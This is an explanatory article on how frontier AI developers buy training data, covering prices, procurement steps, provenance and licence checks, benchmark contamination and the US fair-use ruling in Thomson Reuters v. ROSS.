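# Buying training data for frontier AI models: quality screening, benchmark contamination and legal risk

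## What model developers buy, and the steps of a purchase

Training data is the text, code, images, recordings, worked examples and practice tasks from which an AI model learns. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, once took most of their training data from the open web. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also buy it from newspaper groups, online forums, data brokers and firms that hire lawyers and programmers by the hour. A buyer has to check whether the data will improve the model, whether the seller has the right to sell it, and whether it contains answers to the tests the buyer will later use to measure the model.

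### How a model uses data in training

Developers buy different data for each of the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token a little more likely next time. This process repeats for trillions of tokens. Almost any text will do, since the text itself contains the correct answer to each prediction. Volume and variety matter much more than any single document.

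Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, but each example has to be good. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as a tax lawyer's answer to a client's question. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second model that scores each attempt against a list of criteria.

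What a developer needs to buy depends on the training method. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, point out that one good example is enough for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at a task, with different scores. If the model always passes or always fails, the training program has nothing to compare.

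### Why developers pay when so much is free

Developers buy training data partly because public text is running short. Epoch AI expects them to nearly exhaust good public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. 姚 (2026) cites this forecast in *大模型竞争进入下半场* and adds that everyday web writing has little on medicine, law and precision manufacturing, and contains more and more AI output. Models trained on such output generation after generation can accumulate its errors, an effect known as model collapse.

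Some knowledge never reaches the web. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that professional work depends partly on how a particular company does a task, under its own systems and policies. Foody has a commercial interest in this argument as the head of Mercor, which sells expert work to model developers. Still, the spending fits the argument fairly well, since the largest sums listed below go to new work by experts rather than to old text.

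Developers also buy data to reduce their legal risk. A page that anyone can read is usually still under copyright, and a developer that pays for permission to use it is less exposed to lawsuits.

### What is for sale, and at what price

Publishers and online forums sell access to their archives under licence. A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work in stated ways, usually for a fee and a set period. It does not transfer ownership. A licence to show news summaries in a chatbot's answers, for example, does not necessarily cover training, and any use outside the licence's terms needs some other legal basis.

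Archive deals commonly run for a fixed sum per year. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) gathers several of the known amounts, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists publishers' deals and lawsuits. Below, "reported" means that a figure comes from journalists, and "disclosed" means that the company concerned published it.

| Seller and buyer | Sum | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
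| Reddit, Google | $60m a year | Reported | Lee |
| Reddit, OpenAI | About $70m a year | Estimated | Lee |
| News Corp, OpenAI | Up to $250m over five years | Reported | Lee |
| News Corp, Meta | Up to $50m a year | Reported | Tobitt |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co (*Times of India*), OpenAI | Around $5m a year | Reported as a possible value | Tobitt |
| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | $3m a year | Reported as a possible value | Tobitt |

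Both News Corp deals are worth up to $50m a year. The Meta deal covers the use of articles in Meta's AI products, so it is a poor guide to the price of training text alone.

Ready-made collections come from data brokers and from scraping companies, which copy web pages automatically. Sellers typically charge by volume or ask a flat fee, and they rarely publish prices. The main worry is provenance, the documented history of who made each part of a dataset, how the supplier collected it and under what terms. Even clean, well-organised text may have no provenance. A collection from a thousand websites needs a history for each site, because a seller's assurance about the whole collection is weak evidence about any one page. Two cases on Tobitt's list illustrate how scraped material may reach AI companies. News Corp accuses Brave, a browser company, of scraping its articles and selling them to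 AI companies. In a case over Reddit's material, a judge found it plausible that the AI search company Perplexity conspired to get round access controls with the help of outside scrapers. Neither allegation has been tried yet.

A third kind of purchase is company work records, such as emails, support tickets, planning documents, and code with its change history. Developers want them because they show work in progress, including the mistakes and corrections that a finished report leaves out. The seller may be the company itself, a broker or, if the company has failed, whoever is winding it up. The parties negotiate each price privately.

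Developers buy expert-written tasks and ratings from firms that recruit specialists in large numbers, including Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing. A specialist may write a hard question with a reference answer, set the criteria for marking it, or judge which of two model responses is better. Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools, now sells finished datasets. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

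Those rates are what the expert receives, and the developer pays more. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to reporting by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). If that average held for the lawyer paid $400 an hour, the developer would pay about $600 an hour.

Training environments are the newest of the main purchases. Each is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and graders. One task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that had entered this business. It says a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 replicas would cost $6m.

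Closer copies of real products cost much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000, and whole contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. Two founders independently told the pair that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A small group of insiders reported all these figures, and Barber and Denain expected much to change within a year.

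A buyer can also pay for early access instead of permanent exclusivity. Lee cites an example from outside the AI industry, in which four drug companies paid about $120m in 2019 for nine months' priority access to genetic data from UK Biobank.

Developers sometimes buy environments to test a model, though one seller's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring and comparing models. Its scores are supposed to predict how a model will do on similar work it hasn't seen, and they can do so only if the model hasn't seen the benchmark's questions either.

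Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, their answers or close variants in the training data. A model trained on such data can score well from memory, which may lead its developer to overrate it. Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. For example, some suppliers produce both training data and tests, and Foody says Mercor uses the same network of experts for both.

### The size of the trade

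Mercor is the supplier with the most recent figures. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had raised $750m at a valuation of $20bn and had more than five million experts in its network. Its revenue is known only from press reports. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, cite financial documents showing gross revenue of $614m for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or about $560m, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people, that Mercor now wants Chinese developers as customers too and plans to open an Asian office next year.

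The evidence for its rivals is older or weaker. Snorkel AI raised $350m at a valuation of $3.5bn in September 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. Forward Future (2025) mentions a valuation of about $29bn for Scale AI, which dates from Meta's investment in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that Surge AI was taking in more than $1bn a year and seeking a valuation of $15bn in July 2025. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives revenue of $1.4bn for the whole of 2025 and a valuation of up to $30bn, which came from funding talks and which no investor is known to have paid.

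Nobody publishes a total for the market. Mercor's revenue was running at $2bn a year by June 2026, according to 茄子's account. Adding Surge's 2025 revenue gives about $3.4bn for the two suppliers. This sum is rough because the years differ and neither firm sells only to frontier developers.

Even so, data costs little compared with computing. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1bn on environments over a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure will be nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1bn would cover nine or ten days of computing and infrastructure.

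A developer that buys a bad task can lose more on the compute used to train on it than on the purchase price. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at each task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. One pass over the task then costs 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480, and five passes over the task's lifetime cost $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells such tasks and gains if buyers conclude that they should pay more for them. The $15 is also an assumption, and a developer that runs its own model may well pay less. Even at a much lower token price, though, the compute can cost more than the task.

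### The steps, in order

An order for 2,000 spreadsheet tasks at $1,000 each, for example, costs $2m. Job titles vary between companies, but people in similar roles usually make the decisions.

The research team that will train on the data first writes a specification, which covers the skill it wants to improve, the format, quantity and difficulty of the data, and the tests that a delivery must pass. The team also states whether rivals may buy the same tasks. If $1,000 is the non-exclusive price, exclusivity would raise the order from $2m to between $8m and $10m. Mistakes in the specification are hard to fix later, because a supplier that delivers exactly what the buyer ordered owes nothing more, even if the tasks turn out to be useless.

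The next step is the origin check. The data-acquisition team asks the supplier who wrote each part of the data and what agreements cover it, then decides whether the answers are good enough to continue. Stopping here means losing a few days of staff time, but a developer that finds a problem with authorship or agreements after training may have to remove the data and retrain a model.

Legal review comes next, because lawyers cannot judge rights in material until they know its origin. In-house counsel and privacy specialists decide whether the company may use the data, for which purposes and in which countries. They can normally block a purchase, and they refer large remaining risks to senior management. A legal claim can cost far more than a licence. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book by Lee's figures. The total is six times the most that OpenAI would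 pay News Corp over five years.

Engineers test a sample only after that. It makes sense to settle the legal position first, at least for the test, because even a sample is a copy of someone's work. The buyer should draw the sample at random, because a supplier will pick good items. Data engineers look for errors, duplicates and personal information, and researchers measure whether the material helps a model. The evaluation team searches for benchmark questions and should have the power to reject any it finds. If a tenth of the 2,000 tasks are faulty and nobody notices, the buyer loses $200,000 of the price and, on Mechanize's assumptions, $480,000 of computing. There is no similar dollar figure for undetected contamination, but it can mislead the people who decide whether a model is ready for release.

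The contract turns these findings into obligations. Procurement staff and counsel negotiate it, and an executive with budget authority signs it. It sets out the permitted uses, the supplier's promises about ownership, the buyer's right to reject bad work and each side's security duties. Security is a current concern because *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of a breach. If the contract doesn't assign a loss, the buyer will often bear it.

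When the data arrives, the engineers repeat the sample tests on the full delivery, before the files enter the training store and preferably before the last payment. They do this because the sample can miss bad tasks. If ten of the 2,000 tasks contain benchmark questions and the buyer examined 100 at random, each bad task had a 95% chance of being missed, and the chance that the sample missed all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Quality can also fall after the sample, as the supplier brings in more writers. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control at scale as the main bottleneck of the trade, and one worried about contractors who secretly let a language model do the work. The research lead accepts or rejects the delivery, batch by batch if the contract allows it. A buyer that accepts a bad batch may lose the right to a refund.

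The last step is record-keeping, which continues for as long as the company holds the data or uses models trained on it. A data-governance team records each file's licence, expiry date and every model trained on it, and decides when files must be deleted. Without these records, a developer that receives a complaint about one batch cannot tell which models used it, and may have to treat every model trained since the delivery as suspect.

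## Tracing where a dataset came from and who holds the rights

A dataset for sale often combines material from several sources. A broker's collection of legal text, for example, may contain court opinions, a publisher's articles, forum posts and summaries that a chatbot wrote. The buyer may have the right to train on some of these and not on others, so the origin check begins by splitting the dataset into its sources. Material counts as one source only if the same party made or collected it, in the same way and under the same terms. If a supplier received half its articles from a publisher and scraped the rest from that publisher's website, the buyer should count two sources.

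For each source, the buyer asks who created the material, how the supplier collected it, what terms applied at the time, and how the supplier came to hold the right to license it for training. The sequence of transfers and licences from the creator to the supplier is called the chain of title. For example, a freelance journalist might sell an article to a magazine, which licenses its archive to a database company, which in turn licenses it to a broker. If the journalist sold only the right to print the article once, the magazine had no training rights to pass on, and only a new agreement with the journalist can supply them. The chain can also break later, for instance if the database company's licence lets it show articles to library users but not sublicense them.

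The buyer should read the contract behind every link in the chain of rights. Each contract has to allow commercial training, let the holder pass that right on, and cover the period and countries in which the buyer will use the data. The law firm Taylor Wessing similarly advises buyers of finished AI products to ask whether the vendor made or commissioned the material, and whether the vendor's own licence includes a right to sublicense.

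One item can have several rights holders. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset made of excerpts from 539 Wikipedia articles and more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about them. SQuAD's creators may own the questions but not the excerpts. Forum posts usually belong to the users who wrote them, so a forum can license only what its users agreed to when they signed up. Commissioned work can also contain other people's material. Thomson Reuters, for example, sued the legal-search company Ross Intelligence over training memos that Ross had bought from a contractor.

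### Why a licence label may be wrong

Suppliers often build on public datasets from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, or from GitHub, its equivalent for code. Dataset pages usually have a licence label, such as MIT or Apache-2.0 (permissive licences that allow commercial use) or a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Some licences have a share-alike condition requiring anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms. The uploader chooses the label and may not be the person who made the data.

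The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and AI researchers, checked such labels for 1,858 public fine-tuning datasets. Mahari and colleagues describe five steps, which a buyer can copy:

1. Gather every licence that anyone has reported for the dataset, on any site or in the accompanying paper.
2. Look for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself, and not just to the code.
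3. Identify the type of licence.
4. Record whether it allows commercial use and whether it requires attribution or share-alike. If there are several licences, use the strictest.
5. Note the original source of the text and who created the dataset, because lawyers may want to weigh more than the licence.

Hugging Face had no usable label for 69% of the datasets, and the annotators reduced that share to 31%. They judged the labels too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data. Those rates include restricted datasets that had no label. Buyers more often need to know how far to trust a label that permits commercial use, and those labels were less reliable. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as commercially usable, the annotators agreed on only 176, or 38%. They found no data licence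 for 164, and the remaining 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use.

Uploaders' usual mistake was to assume that the licence on a repository's code also covered the data. The figure of 122 may be somewhat too high, because the annotators counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and it is disputable whether those terms bind people who never agreed to them. The audit is also three years old and covers public datasets, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for a private broker's stock.

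A dataset's licence label can also be correct while the material inside the dataset carries different terms. The initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), compares the licences of nearly 4,000 public datasets with the terms on their source content. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions.

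### Following licences through derived datasets

Datasets are often made from other datasets, and restrictions get lost on the way. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built a program at LG AI Research to follow them back. It finds the datasets, websites, models and tools behind a dataset, then repeats the search for each of those until it finds nothing more. It scores every item from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on legal criteria such as permission to modify, duration and territory. The dataset's full score is

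R = Σ w_c × min R_c(d)

where w_c is the weight of criterion c, and the minimum is the lowest score on that criterion for the dataset or anything it came from. Suppose there are two criteria, each with a weight of 0.5. A dataset that scores 5 and 4 looks safe on its own, at 4.5. If one of its sources scores 1 and 5, the full score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

The team started from 3,612 datasets, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. Judged only by their own license terms, 2,852 looked fit for commercial use, but only 605 (21%) still did after the program traced their sources. UltraFeedback, one of those that failed, is labeled with an MIT license but depends on output from OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web.

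Under the strict scoring rule, a dataset fails if any of its sources fails, and crawled web text counts as high risk whether or not a court would excuse the copying. The 21% is therefore better read as the share with no visible problem than as the share a developer may lawfully use.

Tracing a dataset's sources by hand is slow and misses some of them. In a test of LG's program NEXUS on 216 datasets, lawyers scored 64% for finding what each dataset was made from and the program scored 81%, measured against answers that five legal experts had agreed on. The lawyers took 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset, while the program took 53 seconds and cost $0.29. LG was testing its own tool, however, and acknowledges in *About NEXUS* that errors can remain even after lawyers have checked the program's findings. It makes sense to have software list the sources and lawyers examine the large or doubtful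 ones.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. About 62% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive terms remained in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, and share-alike terms in 4.7%. In an extreme case, Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label although nobody who applied that label had the right to license the books.

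These figures count changes of licence label, which are not always breaches. For example, it is unsettled whether a model trained on share-alike text has to carry the same licence. The sample is also narrow, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Still, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model was given a definite licence that its dataset lacked. A short watch list that includes ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus would therefore help a buyer catch a large share of these cases.

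Even a correctly labelled dataset may come without its licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets with permissive labels lacked the text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The creators may well have meant to give permission, but the buyer has no document to rely on and often no named owner to contact. The buyer should ask the supplier for the licence file.

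### Documents to ask for

The supplier should hand over its records before the buyer spends much on tests. Each document supports a specific claim, and different documents can be false in different ways.

| Document | What it helps to prove | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, a written account of how and from what the supplier made the dataset | Which sources the supplier has declared | The author leaves out a source, or doesn't know about earlier repackaging |
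| Machine-readable metadata | Which source and processing steps lie behind each file | The supplier copies a wrong label into the field |
| Collection log | When, from what address and by what method the supplier downloaded each item | The supplier writes the log afterwards, or records only its download of another firm's scrape |
| Contributor agreement | That a named person transferred or licensed the work | The person copied the work, or signed for a different project |
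| Subcontractor list | Which other firms made or handled the data | The list omits firms that the subcontractors hired |
| Upstream licence | That the supplier may sublicense for training | The licence has expired, covers only display, or comes from someone without the rights |

Metadata is the easiest of these to check at scale. In February, MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, announced version 1.1 of Croissant, a format for describing datasets. A Croissant file can link each record to its source, to each processing step, and to the person or program responsible. It can also hold usage rules in a form that software can compare with a planned use. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but that count covers the whole format, and many of the files may have nothing in the new provenance fields. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, now requires dataset submissions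 to include metadata on how the authors created the data and on its limitations. Commercial suppliers don't have to provide this metadata unless a buyer requires it.

A second standard comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists its eight headings: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The standards body OASIS is turning this into a formal specification. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) dates the draft 7 May 2026 and sets a 12 June deadline for comments. A buyer requesting metadata in this form should name the version, since the final text may differ.

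Software can confirm that a supplier has filled in every field, but not that the entries are true. Buyers can look for false entries by requesting several documents and comparing them, since a dishonest supplier would have to keep them all consistent. For instance, the number of files in the collection log should match the metadata, and the names on the contributor agreements should match the supplier's payment records. If they don't match, an honest supplier can usually explain why.

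### Testing the supplier's account

The cheapest independent test is to draw random items from each source, pick an unusual phrase from each item, and search the web for the exact words. If 2% of a source's items are copies and a search would find half of those, each item has a 1% chance of producing a match. A sample of 300 then has a 95% chance of producing at least one match (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The buyer needs 300 items from each source because a sample of the whole dataset can easily miss a small bad source.

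The meaning of a match depends on what the supplier has told the buyer about the data. Licensed news articles should match text on the publisher's website. But if the supplier says a hired engineer wrote an original answer, a match casts doubt on that claim, unless someone posted the answer online after the engineer wrote it.

For books and papers, the buyer can compare titles, ISBNs and file hashes with lists of the contents of known pirate or restricted collections. This way, the buyer doesn't have to download a pirated collection to check for it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it matches only if two files are identical. If the text has been reformatted, the buyer needs to compare long runs of words instead. A matching title is weak evidence of piracy, because publishers license books that pirates have also copied. It is much stronger evidence if the dataset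 contains the same scanning errors as one particular pirated copy.

Watermarks can identify the copy that a supplier used. Photo agencies print their names across preview images, and some journal sites stamp each PDF with the name of the subscribing library and the download date. Publishers of maps and dictionaries have sometimes planted invented entries to catch copyists. If a supplier described material as its own, finding such a mark in it is close to decisive evidence that the material came from someone else. The absence of marks means little, since routine cleaning removes headers, footers and image borders.

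For scraped material, the buyer samples addresses and download times from the collection log and uses a web archive to look up the terms each site had on those dates. Suppliers sometimes rely on terms that a site had replaced before the download. The buyer can also use the download times to spot an invented log, because a page that reports on an event in June cannot have been downloaded that March.

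Interviews work best for commissioned data. The buyer should choose which subcontractors and contributors to interview, speak to them without the supplier present, and ask what they made, what they worked from, what they signed and how long each item took. The buyer can then check their answers against the supplier's figures. Suppose a supplier says 40 lawyers wrote 12,000 memos in eight weeks. That is 300 memos each, or 7.5 per working day. If the lawyers say a memo takes two hours, they would have had to work 15 hours a day. Either there were more writers than the supplier admits, or some of the memos came from somewhere else, possibly a chatbot.

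### Data written by other companies' models

Contract terms as well as copyright may restrict the use of text from another company's model. In 2023 OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", which frontier models plainly do. Mahari and colleagues found OpenAI output in about 12% of the datasets they audited. Providers revise their terms, so the first version to check is the one in force when the supplier generated the text.

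Such a clause binds the customer who accepted it. A supplier that made the data using its own account may be in breach, but it is uncertain whether the provider could enforce the clause against a buyer who never agreed to it. Mahari and colleagues note that the provider might try other claims, such as unfair competition. A buyer that has its own account with the same provider may also have accepted similar terms directly.

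Copyright may help the provider less. Anthropic has complained that rivals learned from its Claude models through millions of queries. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) argues that this may not infringe copyright if nobody owns copyright in the output. Even if that is right, it does not excuse a breach of contract.

The buyer should ask for the name and version of every model involved, the dates of use, the account holder and a copy of the terms. This includes models that only translated, rephrased or rated the items. UltraFeedback, for example, contains GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. Some traces of model output are easy to search for, such as stock refusals or a chatbot naming its maker, but a careful supplier will have deleted them.

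Generated text can still carry a licence risk when the model that produced it has downloadable weights and a permissive label. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models that derive from other models or have other models derived from them, and found a licence risk or a labelling conflict in 55% of them. The buyer therefore has to trace the model's licence back as it would a dataset's. The simplest solution is for the supplier to generate the text with the buyer's own model.

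### A worked example

Suppose a supplier offers 60,000 items on repairing industrial machinery for $600,000, or $10 each. The set contains 30,000 articles from a trade publisher, 20,000 answers the supplier commissioned from engineers, and 10,000 threads from a repair forum.

The publisher confirms in writing that its staff wrote the articles and that the supplier may sublicense them for training. The engineers' signed agreements transfer their rights, a search for 300 of the answers finds no copies online, and ten engineers chosen by the buyer describe the work as the supplier did. The forum threads fail the check. The supplier's datasheet lists them under the MIT licence, but the buyer traces that label to a GitHub repository, where it covers only the scraping code. The forum's archived terms from the download date allow only personal and research use. The forum could still sell the missing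 permission, because its users have given it a licence that it can pass on.

The buyer's researchers estimate the full set is worth $900,000 to the company, or $650,000 without the threads. The forum asks $180,000 for a training licence, and waiting for it would cost the buyer about $20,000.

| Choice | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the threads and pay for 50,000 items | $650,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
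| License the threads at the buyer's expense | $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| License the threads at the supplier's expense | $900,000 | $620,000 | $280,000 |
| Walk away | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the buyer has to pay for the forum licence, dropping the threads is better unless the forum cuts its price below $130,000. But the supplier was charging for rights it didn't have, so the buyer has a good argument that the supplier should pay. Whoever pays, the buyer should sign with the forum directly, so that its rights to the threads don't depend on the supplier. If it drops the threads, it should first ask whether the engineers used them to write any of their answers, because those answers would have to be dropped too.

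Walking away makes sense if the failure casts doubt on the rest of the set. If removing the articles and answers later and retraining a model would cost $2m, the expected loss exceeds the $150,000 gain once the buyer puts the chance of having to do so above 7.5%. Mistaking a code licence for a data licence is a common error and need not raise the estimate that far. But if the supplier had altered the forum's terms before sending them, the chance would probably be higher than 7.5%.

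## When US courts treat training on copied works as fair use

When a buyer checks whose work a dataset contains, it often finds material that nobody has licensed for training. In the United States, a developer may still train on that material if the copying counts as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The developer needs a defence because training involves copying the works into storage and memory, often many times.

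As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether copying works to train AI models is fair use (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The only appeals court to have ruled decided against the developer. Two trial judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, and a large group of cases against OpenAI was awaiting a decision.

### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to consider:

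1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask what the developer copied the work for and whether the use is commercial. It helps the developer if the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original has needed some further justification.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished works get more than published ones.
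3. The amount copied. Developers nearly always copy whole works, so the argument is about whether their purpose required it.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. Judges ask whether the copying costs the owner sales. They disagree about whether to count the fee that the developer would have paid for a training licence.

Judges weigh the factors together, so a developer can lose on one or two and still win the case. The fourth factor usually matters most, followed by the first.

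### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that sold an AI search engine for lawyers. A lawyer typed a question in plain language, and the engine returned passages from a collection of about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. The engine was not generative and wrote no text of its own. To train it, ROSS needed legal questions paired with good and bad answers.

Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, write short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, called headnotes, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused ROSS a licence and that ROSS then went to a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026).

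The contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), writers at LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, built questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes because that was an easy way to frame them. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so ROSS was getting Westlaw's editors' choice of passage as well as their wording.

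Thomson Reuters sued ROSS. ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the matching memo questions, although those questions differed significantly from the judicial opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and found that for 2,243 headnotes no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In February 2025 he ruled that the copying was not fair use. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. ROSS had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

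On appeal, ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be protected by copyright. The court disagreed. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and the editors had chosen which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. A buyer therefore can't assume that notes on public documents are free to use just because the documents are.

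The court then turned to fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through its reasoning factor by factor.

To show that its purpose differed from Westlaw's, ROSS pointed out that its users never saw a headnote. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but it looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

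ROSS relied on two groups of earlier cases. In the Google Books case, a court had allowed Google to scan whole libraries for a search tool. That tool had a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them, whereas ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. In several software cases, courts had allowed copying that was necessary to make programs work together. ROSS did not need to copy the headnotes, because its writers could have drafted questions from the ten million free opinions, and the court wrote that copying is not justified by being easier.

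The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, since Thomson Reuters had published the headnotes and they were largely factual.

At trial, Bibas counted the amount copied in ROSS's favour because its product showed no headnotes to the public, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports in *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is*. On appeal, the Third Circuit counted it against ROSS because it decided that ROSS had taken more than it needed. ROSS argued that it took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000, ten times the number in the judgment. The argument failed at either number because the court treated each headnote as a complete work.

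The market-effect factor in the fair use test favoured Thomson Reuters. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would switch from Westlaw, and some law firms did.

The court did not decide when a buyer is liable for a supplier's copying, because ROSS did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. Under US law, a buyer can still be liable for the copies it makes itself when it stores the memos and trains on them, even if it didn't know that the text was copied.

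### Did the court rule on training licences?

Some reports describe a much broader ruling. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the Third Circuit ruled that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. If that were right, most unlicensed training on news, music and stock photographs would carry serious legal risk.

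The opinion probably doesn't go that far. Its summary of the fair-use holding gives two reasons: ROSS aimed to be a direct competitor, and it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The summary doesn't mention licences. Brinsa also attributes the market finding to ROSS's substitute for Westlaw.

A brief from the other side of the debate supports the same conclusion. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed it in October in the litigation against OpenAI. The Alliance argues that licensing markets for training exist and that harm to them counts. A holding like the one Mills describes would be the best authority available for that argument, but the Alliance cites *ROSS* only in its argument about purpose.

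The confusion may come from the trial ruling. Bibas did consider training licences, and wrote that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", as quoted in Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). He also faulted ROSS for failing to show that no such market existed, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Thomson Reuters repeated the argument on appeal, and also claimed direct competition and harm to its exclusive use of its own content for training, according to the law firm Baker Botts. But an appeals court can affirm an order without adopting every reason the trial judge gave for it.

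### How far the ruling reaches

ROSS's system only retrieved existing text, and it competed directly with the company whose work ROSS copied. A general-purpose model writes new text and has thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to any one source. The ruling also binds only the courts in the Third Circuit, but that circuit includes Delaware, where many AI companies are incorporated and copyright owners can generally sue them.

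In April 2026 the same court decided that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, had probably made fair use of copyrighted technical standards when it republished them word for word. The court reasoned that UpCodes was telling the public what the law was, and that the standards' owner had failed to prove that it lost its market. ROSS cited this decision, but Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) noted that Thomson Reuters seemed to have better evidence of concrete harm.

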